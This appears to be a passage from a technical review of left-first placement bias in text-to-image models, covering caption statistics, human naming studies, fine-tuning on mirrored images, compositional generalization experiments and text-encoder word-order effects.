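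A simple model turns these rates into a correction. Suppose that the judge answers "A" regardless of the picture in a share $b$ of cases and answers correctly in the rest. If $p$ is the true share of pairs with the first-named thing on the left, the measured share is

$$m = b + (1-b)\,p \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{m-b}{1-b}$$

Swapping the options would change the answer in exactly the share $b$ of cases, so the reversal rates can serve as estimates of $b$. If $b$ is 5.3%, LAION's share falls from 89.2% to 88.6% after correction. If $b$ is 32.5%, the corrected shares are 84.0% for LAION and 81.0% for DataComp. LAION's true share would be 50% only if the judge ignored the picture 78% of the time. The question may have added a few points to the result, but it is very unlikely to have created the pattern.

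### Why people name the left-hand thing first

Experiments on how people name pictures show the same regularity and link it to reading. In *Literacy overrides effects of animacy*, Dolscheid, Schlenter and Penke (2024) showed adults an animal and an object side by side and asked them to name both. Each animal appeared on the left for half the participants and on the right for the rest. The 24 German speakers named the left-hand picture first in 95% of trials, and in 94% even when that meant naming the object before the animal. The 25 Arabic speakers, whose script runs from right to left, named the left-hand picture first in only 37%.

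All the Arabic speakers lived in Germany and could also read a left-to-right script, which probably diluted the difference. Five named every pair from right to left, and four named every pair from left to right. Analyzed separately, the Arabic speakers showed no statistically significant effect of position. Those who didn't use German at work did show a clear right-to-left preference, but Dolscheid and colleagues made that comparison only after seeing the data.

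They also tested 24 German children aged three to five who had not yet learned to read. The children tended to name the animal first, whichever side it was on. If a left-first order came from the layout of the eyes or the brain, the children should have shown it too. Earlier experiments that Dolscheid and colleagues review are also evidence against that explanation. English and Dutch speakers start on the left, as do readers of Kannada, an Indian language with a left-to-right script, while illiterate adults have no consistent preference.

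Reading direction also affects the reverse task of turning words into a layout. In *Reading direction causes spatial biases in mental model construction in language understanding*, people heard sentences of the form "the A is between the B and the C" and drew what they heard. They mostly drew the objects in the order they were mentioned. They put A in the middle, and their reading experience influenced which side they chose for B. An image generator has a similar task, but it can learn the convention only from captions.

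Speakers of languages written from left to right also tend to imagine the agent, the one who acts, on the left. *Describing Events* reports that speakers expected the agent to be to the left of the person acted upon, and tended to make the left-hand figure the subject of the sentence. The review in *The Alignment of Agent-First Preferences with Visual Event Representations* reports that German adults who arranged pictures to match a sentence put the agent on the left, Hebrew speakers put it on the right, and children who could not yet read had no preference. However, *Literacy shapes thought* describes an experiment that found no effect of reading direction when English and Arabic speakers drew stick figures for single verbs such as "chase", perhaps because a lone verb gives no sequence of nouns to follow.

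This second habit matters because it could shape the pictures as well as the captions. If an illustrator puts the chaser on the left and a writer mentions the chaser first, the order in the caption will match the order in the picture, even if the writer never thinks about sides. *Asymmetric practices of reading and writing shape visuospatial attention and discrimination* reports that people also tend to place groups they stereotype as more active, such as men and the young, to the left of women and the old. The web statistics combine all these influences, but the naming experiment shows that the describer's habit is enough to produce the match on its own, because the experimenters decided which picture went on which side.

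Salience competes with position in determining what people describe first. *Human Attention in Image Captioning* (2019) recorded people's eye movements as they described pictures, and found that the objects they named first received a larger share of their gaze than those they named later. Annotators' instructions also tend to favour salience. The guidelines in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) tell annotators to follow the order in which subjects appear, and otherwise to start with the most striking one. *Investigating Spatial Attention Bias in Vision-Language Models* found no instruction to start on the left in the guidelines for two widely used datasets, PixMo and Visual Genome. However, salience gives little guidance when two things of similar importance stand side by side, and Zhang and colleagues' filter selects scenes with that layout.

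### Captions written by machines

Many image generators now train on captions from vision-language models. Zeng and colleagues, for example, had a larger Qwen3-VL model write five captions for each image. Whether such captions strengthen the left-first pattern depends on the order in which these models describe things, and the evidence is mixed.

On artificial layouts, these models are even more regular than people. The 97% left-first rate mentioned earlier for Qwen2.5-VL-7B was measured on pairs of photographs joined side by side. AIN, a model fine-tuned on Arabic, had the same rate. In *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025), a model listed four objects in a two-by-two grid in reading order, row by row, for every test image.

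Ordinary photographs give a different result. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-VL-8B which animals, vehicles, furniture or other objects appeared in photographs from COCO. Among pairs of things it named, the left one came first only 53.1% of the time, but the larger one came first 70.8% of the time. Mirroring the photograph reversed the order of 13.4% of pairs, while darkening it slightly reversed 3.9%. A model that always worked from left to right would have reversed almost all of them when the photograph was mirrored. The model did list the contents of a row of panels from left to right, so the 97% figure may be largely due to the use of two joined pictures.

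Machine-written captions might therefore weaken the correlation that image generators learn. But Gandikota and colleagues studied lists of names, not captions, and they included things that overlapped or stood one above the other, which Zhang and colleagues would have excluded. Running the same filters on machine-written captions would test this directly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that automatic captions may reinforce the bias, but they give only a handful of examples and no count.

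Some datasets deliberately build in a reading order. *GroundCap* (2025) numbers the objects in each picture from top to bottom and left to right before captioning, to make references to them predictable.

No one appears to have tested the effect with Arabic or Hebrew prompts. All the prompts that Zhang and colleagues print are in English, and they searched an English-language subset of LAION. If the order rule comes from captions, a generator trained on enough Arabic captions written by Arabic readers should put the first-named thing on the right, or at least show a weaker left-hand preference. The result for AIN is weak evidence on this question, because AIN is a captioning model and its developers adapted an existing model instead of training one from scratch on Arabic. Translating the prompts for an English-trained generator would be an equally weak test, since the generator might apply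 the English rule to Arabic words.

### Are the models more extreme than their data?

A generator that merely reproduced the frequencies in its captions would put the first-named thing on the left about as often as the captions do. The homogenization scores from OTS-Bench allow a rough comparison. FLUX-dev's score of 88.8 means that 94.4% of its pictures share one arrangement, and the aligned and reversed prompts indicate that this arrangement has the first-named thing on the left. The odds of that placement are about 17 to 1, compared with 8 to 1 in LAION.

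Five other models exceed LAION's 89.2%: Qwen-Image at 95.8%, Midjourney v7 at 93.4%, GPT-Image at 93.2%, SD3.5 at 92.1% and Nano Banana at 90.5%. Nano Banana's margin is small enough to be due to chance. Kling-v2 (88.6%), DALL-E 3 (85.2%) and SDXL (76.3%) fall below the LAION figure.

This suggests, but does not prove, that some generators amplify the pattern, possibly through guidance, which multiplies the effect of the prompt. The models' actual training captions may be more one-sided than LAION's. The sentences also differ, since OTS-Bench joins its two subjects with "and", whereas the web sample also includes phrases such as "a man with a dog". The German speakers in the naming experiment, who produced phrases like "fish and shoe", started on the left 95% of the time, and 97% when both pictures showed animals or both showed objects. If web captions with "and" are that regular, most of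 the models are not amplifying the pattern. Splitting the LAION result by construction would help to settle this, but Zhang and colleagues do not do so.

### Breaking the link with mirrored pictures

To test whether the correlation in the captions causes the matching tendency in the models, Zhang and colleagues removed the correlation. They took 2,000 captioned pictures of two clearly separated things, with the first-named thing on the left, and added a mirrored copy of each under the same caption. In the resulting set, the order of mention did not predict which thing was on the left.

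They then fine-tuned FLUX-dev and Qwen-Image on this set with LoRA adapters. They kept the text encoder fixed, so any change had to come from how the image network used the encoded prompt. Training took 10,000 steps with one picture per step, or about two and a half passes through the 4,000 pictures.

| Model | Text-to-image homogenization | Aligned (%) | Reversed (%) | Order effect | Grounding effect |
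|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX-dev | 88.8 | 79.8 | 24.7 | 55.1 | 4.5 |
| FLUX-dev, fine-tuned | 47.4 | 83.2 | 49.3 | 33.9 | 32.5 |
| Qwen-Image | 91.6 | 81.8 | 28.2 | 53.6 | 10.0 |
| Qwen-Image, fine-tuned | 50.8 | 84.7 | 57.7 | 27.0 | 42.4 |

The default weakened sharply but did not disappear. FLUX-dev put the first-named thing on the left in about 74% of pictures, down from 94%, and Qwen-Image did so in about 75%, down from 96%. Zhang and colleagues describe correctness as stable overall, which understates their result, since reversed accuracy doubled in both models, although FLUX-dev only reached chance level.

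The more surprising result is that the grounding effect rose after fine-tuning, by 28 points in FLUX-dev and 32 in Qwen-Image. This comes from the last two columns, which are calculated from the published accuracies as in the previous section. If fine-tuning had only replaced the order rule with random choice, aligned accuracy would have fallen, because the rule had been producing the correct layout on those prompts. With the order effect at its new value and the grounding effect unchanged, both models would have scored about 69% on aligned prompts. FLUX-dev actually scored 83.2% and Qwen-Image 84.7%. The grounding effect also rose several-fold on the log-odds scale, from 0.13 to 0.79 for FLUX-dev and from 0.28 to 1.01 for Qwen-Image, so the increase does not depend on the assumption that the two effects add.

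The new training pictures can't have taught the models where the 9 belongs on a clock, because any clock among them would have appeared both ways round under the same caption. Most likely, the models had already learned many of these layouts, but the order rule kept them from using that knowledge.

Zhang and colleagues do not report a control fine-tuned on the same 2,000 pictures without the mirrored copies. Training on clean pictures of two separate things might by itself have made the models follow prompts more closely, including the words "on a standard clock face". Human raters' average score for prompt alignment did rise, on a seven-point scale, from 3.69 to 4.53 for FLUX-dev and from 3.32 to 4.03 for Qwen-Image. The unmirrored pictures all conformed to the left-first default, so training on them alone would hardly have weakened it. The drop in homogenization is therefore good evidence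 that the correlation matters, but the case for hidden knowledge is less secure without the control.

Image editing gave different results. The models became less likely to give an unassigned action to the left-hand figure, with homogenization scores falling from 42.6 to 25.0 for FLUX-dev and from 83.4 to 32.8 for Qwen-Image. But the order effect stayed at 7.5 points for FLUX-dev and rose from 9.3 to 10.4 for Qwen-Image, a change well within chance. Mirroring breaks the link between order and side, so the errors that remain in editing may depend on something else, such as a link between order and action.

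### What mirroring costs

Mirroring a photograph introduces errors that the caption does not reveal, such as backwards lettering, clocks that run anticlockwise and a brake pedal to the right of the accelerator. It also makes any caption that mentions a side false. This is a minor problem for ordinary web captions, which seldom mention sides, but a serious one for captions written to teach spatial relations. *Getting it Right* describes a dataset of such captions, written by a vision-language model that was instructed to use words such as "left" and "right". Software that flipped these pictures would have to swap the two words in the captions as well.

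Zhang and colleagues found no general loss of quality. Raters' average scores for realism and freedom from artefacts went from 4.93 to 4.86 for FLUX-dev and from 5.08 to 5.24 for Qwen-Image, and ImageReward, an automatic quality score, barely changed. But these measures are broad, and the researchers did not separately test lettering, which mirrored pictures are most likely to damage.

A more basic limit appears if mirroring goes all the way. Suppose that every training picture $x$ has a mirrored copy $Mx$ under the same caption $c$. The two are then equally common, so a model that fits the data perfectly must have

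$$p(x \mid c) = p(Mx \mid c)$$

for every caption. It would have no left-first default, but it would also draw half its clocks backwards, and even the words "on the left" would mean nothing to it. Both accuracies on OTS-Bench would be 50%, and the grounding effect would be zero. The gain from fine-tuning therefore depends on knowledge from earlier, unmirrored training, and on stopping before the new data erases it. Ordinary pairs of people, animals and objects may be a good choice for this purpose, because they target the order rule while rarely showing a keyboard or a clock. Zhang and colleagues report results for only one length of training, so they do not show how soon the gain would start to shrink.

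Changing the captions would avoid the problem. The same picture could appear once with "a man and a woman" and once with "a woman and a man", which would break the correlation and leave the lettering and clocks intact. OmniXRef does something similar by assigning reference images to numbered slots at random. Zeng and colleagues train with several captions per image, so the order could easily be varied there. This works for nouns joined by "and" but not for a caption such as "a cat chasing a mouse", where swapping the nouns changes the meaning. Zhang and colleagues tested only the mirrored pictures.

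## How training turns a skewed dataset into a rule

Stand-in datasets such as LAION can only suggest where a model's rules come from. Researchers can identify the cause in smaller experiments, where they create or select every training picture, train a model from scratch and test it on combinations they held back from training. Two papers from 2024 used this approach to study how a model comes to rely on the wrong cue. One varied which objects appear in which positions, and the other what the captions leave out.

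### Completeness and balance

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Skews in the Phenomenon Space Hinder Generalization in Text-to-Image Generation*, treat a picture as a set of concepts in positions, such as a cup at the top and a key at the bottom. They measure two properties of a training set. The completeness of a position $p$ is the share of all concepts $C$ that appear there at least once:

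$$\mathrm{Completeness}(p) = \frac{\left|\{c \in C : c \text{ appears in position } p\}\right|}{|C|}$$

The balance of a concept $c$ is the entropy of the positions it takes, divided by the highest possible value:

$$\mathrm{Balance}(c) = -\frac{1}{\log M}\sum_{p} P(p \mid c)\,\log P(p \mid c)$$

Here $M$ is the number of positions, and $P(p \mid c)$ is the share of concept $c$'s appearances that are in position $p$. Balance is 0 if the concept always takes the same position and 1 if it takes all positions equally often. The scores for a training set are averages weighted by how often each position or concept occurs.

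Suppose a training set shows four objects stacked in pairs. There are 12 possible pairs, counting each order separately, and coverage is the share of them that appears in training.

| Pairs in the training set | Coverage | Completeness | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup over key, cup over bell, book over key, book over bell | 33% | 50% | 0% |
| The same four, plus key over cup and bell over book | 50% | 100% | 92% |
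| Cup over book, book over key, key over bell, bell over cup | 33% | 100% | 100% |

In the first set, the noun alone determines the position. A rule that puts cups and books on top fits every picture without using the words "on top of". The third set has the same number of pictures, but each object appears once at the top and once at the bottom, so that rule fails. A model could still memorize the pairs, since the cup is above the book whenever the two appear together, and neither score would reveal this.

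Each picture can have two captions, such as "a cup is on top of a key" and "a key is at the bottom of a cup", so an object's position in the picture can vary independently of its position in the sentence. Chang and colleagues calculate both scores twice, once for visual positions (top and bottom) and once for linguistic ones (subject and object).

### Learning to stack icons

The main experiment used between 30 and 90 named icons and U-Nets with 350 million parameters, which were trained to draw one icon above another. The networks were just large enough to fit the training pictures. They were trained on single icons first, so a wrong arrangement was unlikely to result from an inability to draw the icons themselves. The test used every arrangement missing from training.

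When the training set was visually incomplete, test accuracy never reached 100% before training stopped, and with the smaller sets of icons it levelled off below 50%. Training stopped once accuracy had failed to improve for 100 passes through the data. When the set was complete but unbalanced, accuracy rose with balance, and having more icons largely made up for the imbalance. Linguistic skew did less harm, since the models took longer to learn but eventually reached perfect or near-perfect accuracy, except with very few icons.

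Raw coverage predicted accuracy poorly. One complete, fairly well-balanced training set led to higher accuracy than several sets with much higher coverage, and some complete, balanced sets with low coverage produced perfect scores for every number of icons. Results were similar when the model worked on compressed pictures, as Stable Diffusion does.

Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, qualify the finding about coverage. They trained small diffusion transformers on sets of about 15,000 pictures of coloured shapes, with every shape and every colour included in each set. Accuracy on unseen combinations of shape and colour was near 40% when each shape appeared in two colours on average, between 59% and 100% with four colours, and 100% with six or more. In a related test, adding more pictures of the same combinations did not consistently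 improve accuracy.

Higher coverage helped in these experiments, but so did adding colours at the same coverage. Both results can be explained by the number of colours each shape is paired with in training. This explanation also fits Chang and colleagues' finding that more icons make generalization easier. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) similarly conclude that the diversity of combinations matters for vision models in general, and that scale alone does not help.

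In *CoInD*, Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) trained diffusion models on coloured handwritten digits to compare the effects of rare and missing combinations. When the training data included every pairing of digit and colour, 99.98% of generated pictures had the requested digit and colour, even if some pairings were rarer than others. When some pairings were missing, 33.14% did.

A second, more sensitive test added up the model's separate estimates for "4" and "cyan" instead of requesting "a cyan 4". This works only if the digit carries no information about colour. Accuracy was 98.15% when all pairings were equally common in training, 86.10% when some were more common than others, and 7.40% when some were missing. An imbalance can therefore tie two attributes together inside the model even when it does no visible harm to ordinary requests. Training with a loss that penalised such ties made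 the combinations considerably more accurate, especially when some were missing from the training data.

### The right objects on the wrong sides

Chang and colleagues repeated their experiment with photographs from a benchmark called What'sUp, which show two of 15 household objects side by side, with captions such as "plate left of can". The models performed much worse on these. When the researchers varied the visual skew, accuracy on unseen arrangements ranged from 10.2% to 48.6%, and the highest score came from training on the only set that was fully complete and balanced. When they varied the linguistic skew, accuracy ranged from 57.1% to 67.3%.

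Chang and colleagues call the trend consistent, but it has exceptions. The lowest score, 10.2%, came from a visually complete set with a balance of 73%, while a set in which half the objects never appeared in one of the two positions scored 18.8%. Oddly, every linguistically skewed set also beat the visually perfect one. The runs probably differed in ways that the two scores don't capture, and with at most 308 photographs to draw on, small differences could matter a lot.

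The most common error was drawing the correct objects in reversed order, which happened in 41.9% of the pictures that the researchers classified. Only 13.8% were fully correct. So when both objects were right, they were on the wrong sides three times out of four, whereas random placement would have been wrong half the time.

The design of the test helps explain this. The full set of photographs is balanced, so an object that is mostly on the left in the training pictures is mostly on the right in the test pictures. A model that puts each object on the side where it usually appeared in training will therefore do worse than chance. The design also makes all the test scores for skewed training sets worse than they would be on an ordinary mix of prompts.

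The cue in these experiments is the identity of the noun, not the order of mention. A training set could score perfectly on both visual and linguistic completeness and balance and still show the first-named object on the left in every picture. This would happen if "a cup and a book" with the cup on the left appeared as often as "a book and a cup" with the book on the left.

In existing caption sets, nouns seem to have little influence on left-right layout. Chang and colleagues analysed part of Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with detailed annotations, and found a visual balance of 93% for left and right but 49% for top and bottom. Hats usually appear on heads and lamps on tables, but few objects have a usual side. The left-right bias in OTS-Bench is therefore unlikely to come from where particular objects usually appear.

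### When a caption leaves something out

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, followed models through training. They placed each model's output in a concept space, a coordinate system with one axis per attribute, such as colour and size. In one experiment, they trained models on large red, large blue and small red circles, and regularly tested whether the models could draw a small blue one.

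How soon a model learned an attribute depended on what Park and colleagues call its concept signal:

$$\sigma_i = \left|\frac{\partial G(z)}{\partial z_i}\right|$$

The process $G$ turns the attribute values $z$ into a picture, so $\sigma_i$ measures how much the picture changes when attribute $i$ changes. Bright red and bright blue circles differ more, pixel by pixel, than two muted ones, so colour has a stronger signal when the colours are bright. Because the training loss adds up squared errors over the whole picture, learning an attribute with a strong signal reduces the loss more. When the researchers increased the contrast between the colours, the models learned colour in fewer steps, and the same was true of size.

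Before a model could draw the missing combination, it drew one from its training data instead. When prompted for a small blue circle, it drew a small red one if size had the stronger signal and a large blue one if colour did. Park and colleagues call this concept memorization. *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization* (2024) derives the same link between signal and learning speed from a simplified mathematical model.

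The researchers then trained models on pictures of red circles, blue circles and red triangles, with the word "red" removed from a share of the triangle captions. When prompted for a blue triangle, models trained on full captions drew it correctly. As the share of incomplete captions grew, the triangle turned purple, and when all the triangle captions lacked the colour, it came out red. The models had learned to associate the noun "triangle" with red, and this association overrode the word "blue" in the prompt.

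With full captions, two rules fit the training pictures equally well because the training set contains no blue triangles. Either the colour word determines the colour of every shape, or it determines only the colour of circles and triangles are always red. Once some triangle captions omit "red", a model can draw those pictures correctly only by learning that triangles are red. It could learn this as a default that a colour word overrides, but nothing in the training set requires that.

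*What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (Farid, Sahay and colleagues, 2025) confirms the effect with a diffusion transformer trained on four of the eight possible combinations of shape, colour and size. Each of the other four differs from the nearest training combination in one or two attributes.

| Information given in training | Seen combinations (%) | One attribute changed (%) | Two attributes changed (%) |
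|---|---|---|---|
| Exact value of every attribute | 97.3 | 99.0 | 96.9 |
| Full text description | 74.2 | 71.4 | 48.4 |
| Text with some attributes missing | 76.6 | 62.5 | 1.6 |

Switching from exact values to text lowered accuracy everywhere. Leaving attributes out of the text did not lower accuracy on familiar combinations, but almost none of the pictures with two changed attributes were correct. Testing only familiar prompts would not have revealed the problem. The incorrect pictures often resembled the nearest training picture. For example, a prompt for a large blue triangle produced a red one.

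The diffusion transformer's success must come partly from its training method as well as the data. Farid and colleagues also trained MaskGIT, which fills in a picture by choosing from a fixed vocabulary of picture codes. Even with exact attribute values, it drew only 0.7% of the most unfamiliar combinations correctly.

Missing details in captions may also explain why the order in which a prompt mentions objects affects where the model places them. Web captions seldom say which object is on the left or right, just as the altered captions did not say that the triangles were red, so models may have learned to use the order of the nouns instead. This is an inference from the colour experiments. None of the researchers mentioned here trained a generator from scratch with a chosen link between order and side.

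### Abilities that ordinary prompts do not reach

A model that draws the wrong picture may still be able to draw the right one. Park and colleagues saved their models at intervals during training and requested the missing small blue circle in three ways. The first was an ordinary prompt, here a list of attribute values. The second added the direction for "blue" to the model's internal representation of the prompt. The third exaggerated the prompt, for example by changing the colour value from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7).

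With ordinary prompts, some of the five runs reached about 100% accuracy after roughly 8,000 training steps, and others never did. With either of the other methods, all five succeeded after about 6,000 steps. Before that point, neither method worked. The network therefore had to learn to vary colour and size independently before either method could produce the right picture.

The remaining obstacle seems to be in the part of the model that reads the prompt. Park and colleagues took this part from a finished model that responded correctly to ordinary prompts and put it into versions from earlier in training. These versions began to succeed at about the same point in training as the interventions began to work. By then, the image network could already draw the combination, but ordinary prompts did not yet make it do so.

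Incomplete captions widen the gap between what a model can draw and what it draws from an ordinary prompt. When half the triangle captions omitted the colour, exaggerated prompts reliably produced blue triangles after about 1,000 steps, while ordinary prompts still failed in three of five runs after 2,000. In a test with photographs of faces, the model never learned to draw a woman with a hat from an ordinary prompt, even after two million steps. Intervening on its internal representation, however, produced such pictures from about 500,000 steps onwards.

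These results make it more plausible that fine-tuning on mirrored pictures brought out layouts that FLUX-dev and Qwen-Image had already learned. They don't prove it, because the experiments involved only two or three attributes with two values each. The researchers also knew which direction to push, such as "more blue", and there is no obvious equivalent for a clock.

The timing may also be less regular in larger models. Park and colleagues found that the hidden ability appeared at nearly the same step in every run. In language models, *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that the timing depends on the random starting weights. But inserting attention patterns from later in training brought out abilities early in those models too, so a model missing a single component can appear to lack the whole skill.

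### What makes a cue win

Counterexamples matter most because without them, the shortcut and the intended rule have the same training loss, and more pictures of the same kind cannot separate them. In the experiment with coloured digits, the model handled ordinary requests almost perfectly when every combination occurred, even at unequal frequencies, but accuracy fell to a third when some combinations were missing. A few varied counterexamples are therefore more useful than many repetitions of one.

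How often the cue holds in the training data only partly determines the strength of the default. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) trained models on pictures with a known correlation, such as digits that mostly appeared on a particular background colour. The same trained model reproduced the correlation less often than it occurred in the training data when sampled with weak guidance and few denoising steps, and more often with strong guidance or many steps.

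In Stable Diffusion 2.1, changing only the number of steps moved the share of portraits that matched the stereotype of a lawyer as a man between 94.9% and 98.7%. The effect of guidance supports the idea that guidance helps push some generators beyond the regularity of web captions. The network's depth can also add to the effect. *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias* (2025) reports that when models were trained on different mixtures of the digits 6 and 9, the basic model roughly reproduced each mixture, while deeper ones exaggerated it.

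The third influence is how early a model learns the cue. *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics* (Nicoletti, Ma and colleagues, 2026) analyses this mathematically for data that fall into classes. In this analysis, models learn classes with more internal variation first, and frequency is secondary, although a strong imbalance can reverse the order. Tests on pictures of clothing agree, but they measured when a model began to copy its training pictures, not when it learned to draw new ones.

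Layout probably has a strong concept signal, since swapping two animals changes most of the pixels that belong to either. A model should therefore learn early to use any caption cue that predicts layout. This reliance may not last, since many of the models that Park and colleagues trained eventually stopped substituting familiar combinations. It matters more if training ends too soon or does little to correct it.

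About 11% of the LAION pairs are counterexamples to order of mention, with the first-named thing on the right. Most of them probably show only that order is unreliable, because their captions contain no better cue to position. To learn that a fact about clocks should outweigh word order, a model would need pictures in which the two conflict, such as a clock whose caption mentions the 3 before the 9, and few people write captions like that.

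## How word order travels from the prompt to the picture

Skewed captions can explain why an image generator learns to put the first-named thing on the left, but not how the trained model does it. The text encoder has to preserve information about word order, and the attention layers have to turn that information into a location before the image's layout is fixed. Researchers have studied these stages separately, and mostly in different models.

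### What the text encoder passes on

A text encoder can record word order in its vectors by marking each word's position or by mixing in information from the other words. In *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested how much the image network depends on the mixing by removing it while keeping the position information.

For the word "red" in "a red cube", they collected unrelated sentences that also have "red" as the second token, ran them through the encoder and averaged the vectors it produced for "red". The new vector for word $w$ at position $i$ is

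$$\bar e(w,i) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} E(s_k)_i$$

where $s_1,\dots,s_n$ are sentences with $w$ at position $i$, and $E(s_k)_i$ is the encoder's vector at that position in sentence $s_k$. The other words vary from sentence to sentence, so their influence largely averages out, leaving the word's meaning and its position. Spingarn and colleagues call a prompt encoded this way a bag of position-tagged words. For comparison, they also averaged over sentences with the word in any position, which removes the position as well.

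To confirm that position survives in the encoder's output, they guessed the positions of 230,000 caption tokens by matching each one to the most similar averaged vector. Most guesses were exactly right in all three encoders they tested.

They then fed the simplified vectors to three diffusion transformers without retraining the models, using prompts from COCO captions and two benchmarks, DrawBench and GenEval. Gemma-3, a vision-language model, compared each picture with one made from the ordinary vectors. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the picture from the simplified vectors was non-inferior (Gemma preferred it or found no clear difference).

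| Model | DrawBench: meaning only / with position (%) | GenEval: meaning only / with position (%) | COCO: meaning only / with position (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 59.2 / 62.7 | 68.7 / 68.6 | 50.0 / 70.5 |
| FLUX.1 Schnell | 41.4 / 55.9 | 59.0 / 73.7 | 56.9 / 64.9 |
| FLUX.2 Klein | 40.8 / 54.0 | 44.0 / 66.9 | 56.8 / 66.5 |

Spingarn and colleagues summarize the result as at least 65% for most models and prompt sets. This holds for GenEval and COCO, but the DrawBench figures are between 54% and 63%. Adding position helped in eight of the nine comparisons, and it helped even more on a benchmark of long prompts, where the non-inferior share rose from 14–19% to 42–57%.

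These percentages make the simplified vectors look better than they are, because Gemma was instructed to count two equally poor pictures as a tie. On GenEval's own scoring, FLUX.1 Schnell followed a stated position only 31.6% of the time with the ordinary vectors and 36.3% with the position-tagged ones, so in many of the ties on such prompts, both pictures probably failed. FLUX.2 Klein, whose encoder is a large language model, did clearly worse with the simplified vectors, and its success rate on prompts asking for two objects dropped from 92.7% to 58.9%.

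A different method also suggests that word vectors carry little context. Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the Flow*, encoded a full prompt, replaced all the vectors except those of one word or phrase with padding, and looked at what FLUX.1 Schnell drew. In 89% of 15,950 pairs of items, the picture for one item contained no trace of the other. For example, the vector for "dog" in "a green dog" carried no visible information about green. This method detects context only if it appears as a visible object or property, so it would miss a position tag.

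Older U-Net models did much worse with position-tagged vectors. Stable Diffusion 2.1 was non-inferior in 0.2% of DrawBench comparisons and SDXL in 4%. Spingarn and colleagues conclude that U-Nets rely on the text encoder to interpret language, whereas diffusion transformers do much of the interpretation themselves. To compare the two designs fairly, the team trained a small network of each kind on pictures of two coloured shapes, using the same T5 encoder. The transformer was non-inferior in 67.56% of comparisons and the U-Net in 26.27%.

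The choice of encoder therefore cannot be the whole explanation. But an average of many vectors is unlike any vector a network was trained on, and U-Nets may handle unfamiliar inputs less well. The pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL bore no relation to their prompts and resembled one another, which looks more like a general breakdown than a failure to link adjectives with nouns.

The image network needs only position tags to follow an order rule. If the tags mark "cat" as the second token and "dog" as the fifth, the network can put the cat on the left. Spingarn and colleagues did not record which object appeared on which side, but their vectors would be a good way to test this. If the network gets word order from the tags, it should still place the first-named object on the left by default when given position-tagged vectors, and that default should disappear when the tags are removed.

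### Early words count for more

Word order can also affect how strongly each word influences the picture. CLIP's text encoder and most large language models read in one direction only, which a causal mask $M$ enforces inside their attention layers:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}+M}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V, \qquad M_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } j \le i \\ -\infty & \text{if } j > i \end{cases}$$

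The mask gives zero weight to every token $j$ that comes after token $i$. In "a cat and a dog", the vector for "dog" therefore includes information from "cat", but not vice versa.

*A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)* linked this asymmetry to the animals missing from Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures. Pictures with only the first-named animal outnumbered those with only the second by a ratio of 2.30, and swapping the names reversed the imbalance, to 0.46.

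The researchers then replaced the vector of the second animal with one from a prompt such as "a photo of a dog", which has "dog" in the same position but no cat before it. The ratio fell from 2.30 to 1.45, which removes a little over half of the imbalance on a logarithmic scale. Mixing between the two animals is therefore part of the cause, but the first-named animal kept some advantage. The replacement also reduced the share of pictures with both animals from 12.25% to 7%.

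The end-of-text marker and the padding after it may account for some of the remaining advantage. They come last, so their vectors contain information from the whole prompt. When the researchers blanked out the vectors of all the words, 96% of pictures still contained at least one of the animals or a blend of the two. Losing the information in the padding may also help to explain the collapse of the U-Nets with position-tagged vectors, because Spingarn and colleagues filled the padding positions with vectors from an empty prompt.

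More recent studies find that CLIP-type encoders favour early words in general. These studies measure retrieval (matching captions to pictures), not image generation. Wu and Albreiki (2025), in *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models*, cut captions into six segments, masked all but one and moved that one to different positions. With a version of CLIP for long captions, the opening segment retrieved the right picture 58% of the time from its usual place but only 28% of the time when moved to the end. Training on captions with shuffled sentences raised the 28% to 38%. The order of information in the training captions therefore contributes to the bias but does not fully explain it. Ordinary CLIP showed a weaker bias of the same kind on short captions.

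In *CLIP Is Shortsighted*, Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) repeated the sentence "This is a photo." at the start of captions, which moved the informative words later without changing the content. Retrieval got worse in all four encoders they tested. They trace the problem in long-caption models to a shortcut in the encoder's training. Long captions usually open with a summary sentence, so the encoder can match pictures to captions while largely ignoring the rest. When they dropped the summary sentence from the training captions, sampled from the remaining sentences and added padding at the start, the encoder became much less sensitive to sentence order.

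Encoders taken from language models can have the same weakness. Ma, Zong and colleagues (*Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Prompt Encoding*, 2024) tested whether pictures matched each adjective-noun pair in a prompt. With LLaMA3-8B as the encoder, pictures matched pairs near the end of the prompt less well. With T5, whose encoder has no causal mask, they matched pairs about equally well throughout. To correct the weakness, the researchers added a few layers without a mask after the language model, so that the encoding of early words could reflect later ones.

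None of this explains why the first-named thing should go on the left. A stronger signal for the cat might make it larger, or the only animal in the picture, but does not favour either side. FLUX-dev also takes its word vectors from T5, and it still nearly always puts the first-named thing on the left. Causal masking can explain neglected objects in models such as Stable Diffusion 1.4, but the left-first default does not depend on it.

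### Position without the relation

The finding that encoders preserve word order seems to conflict with complaints that they lose spatial relations. *CoMPaSS* (2024), a method for improving spatial accuracy, starts from such a complaint. "A cat to the left of a dog" and "a dog to the right of a cat" describe the same layout, so an encoder that represented the layout should treat them as equivalent. Both CLIP and T5 failed a test based on this equivalence.

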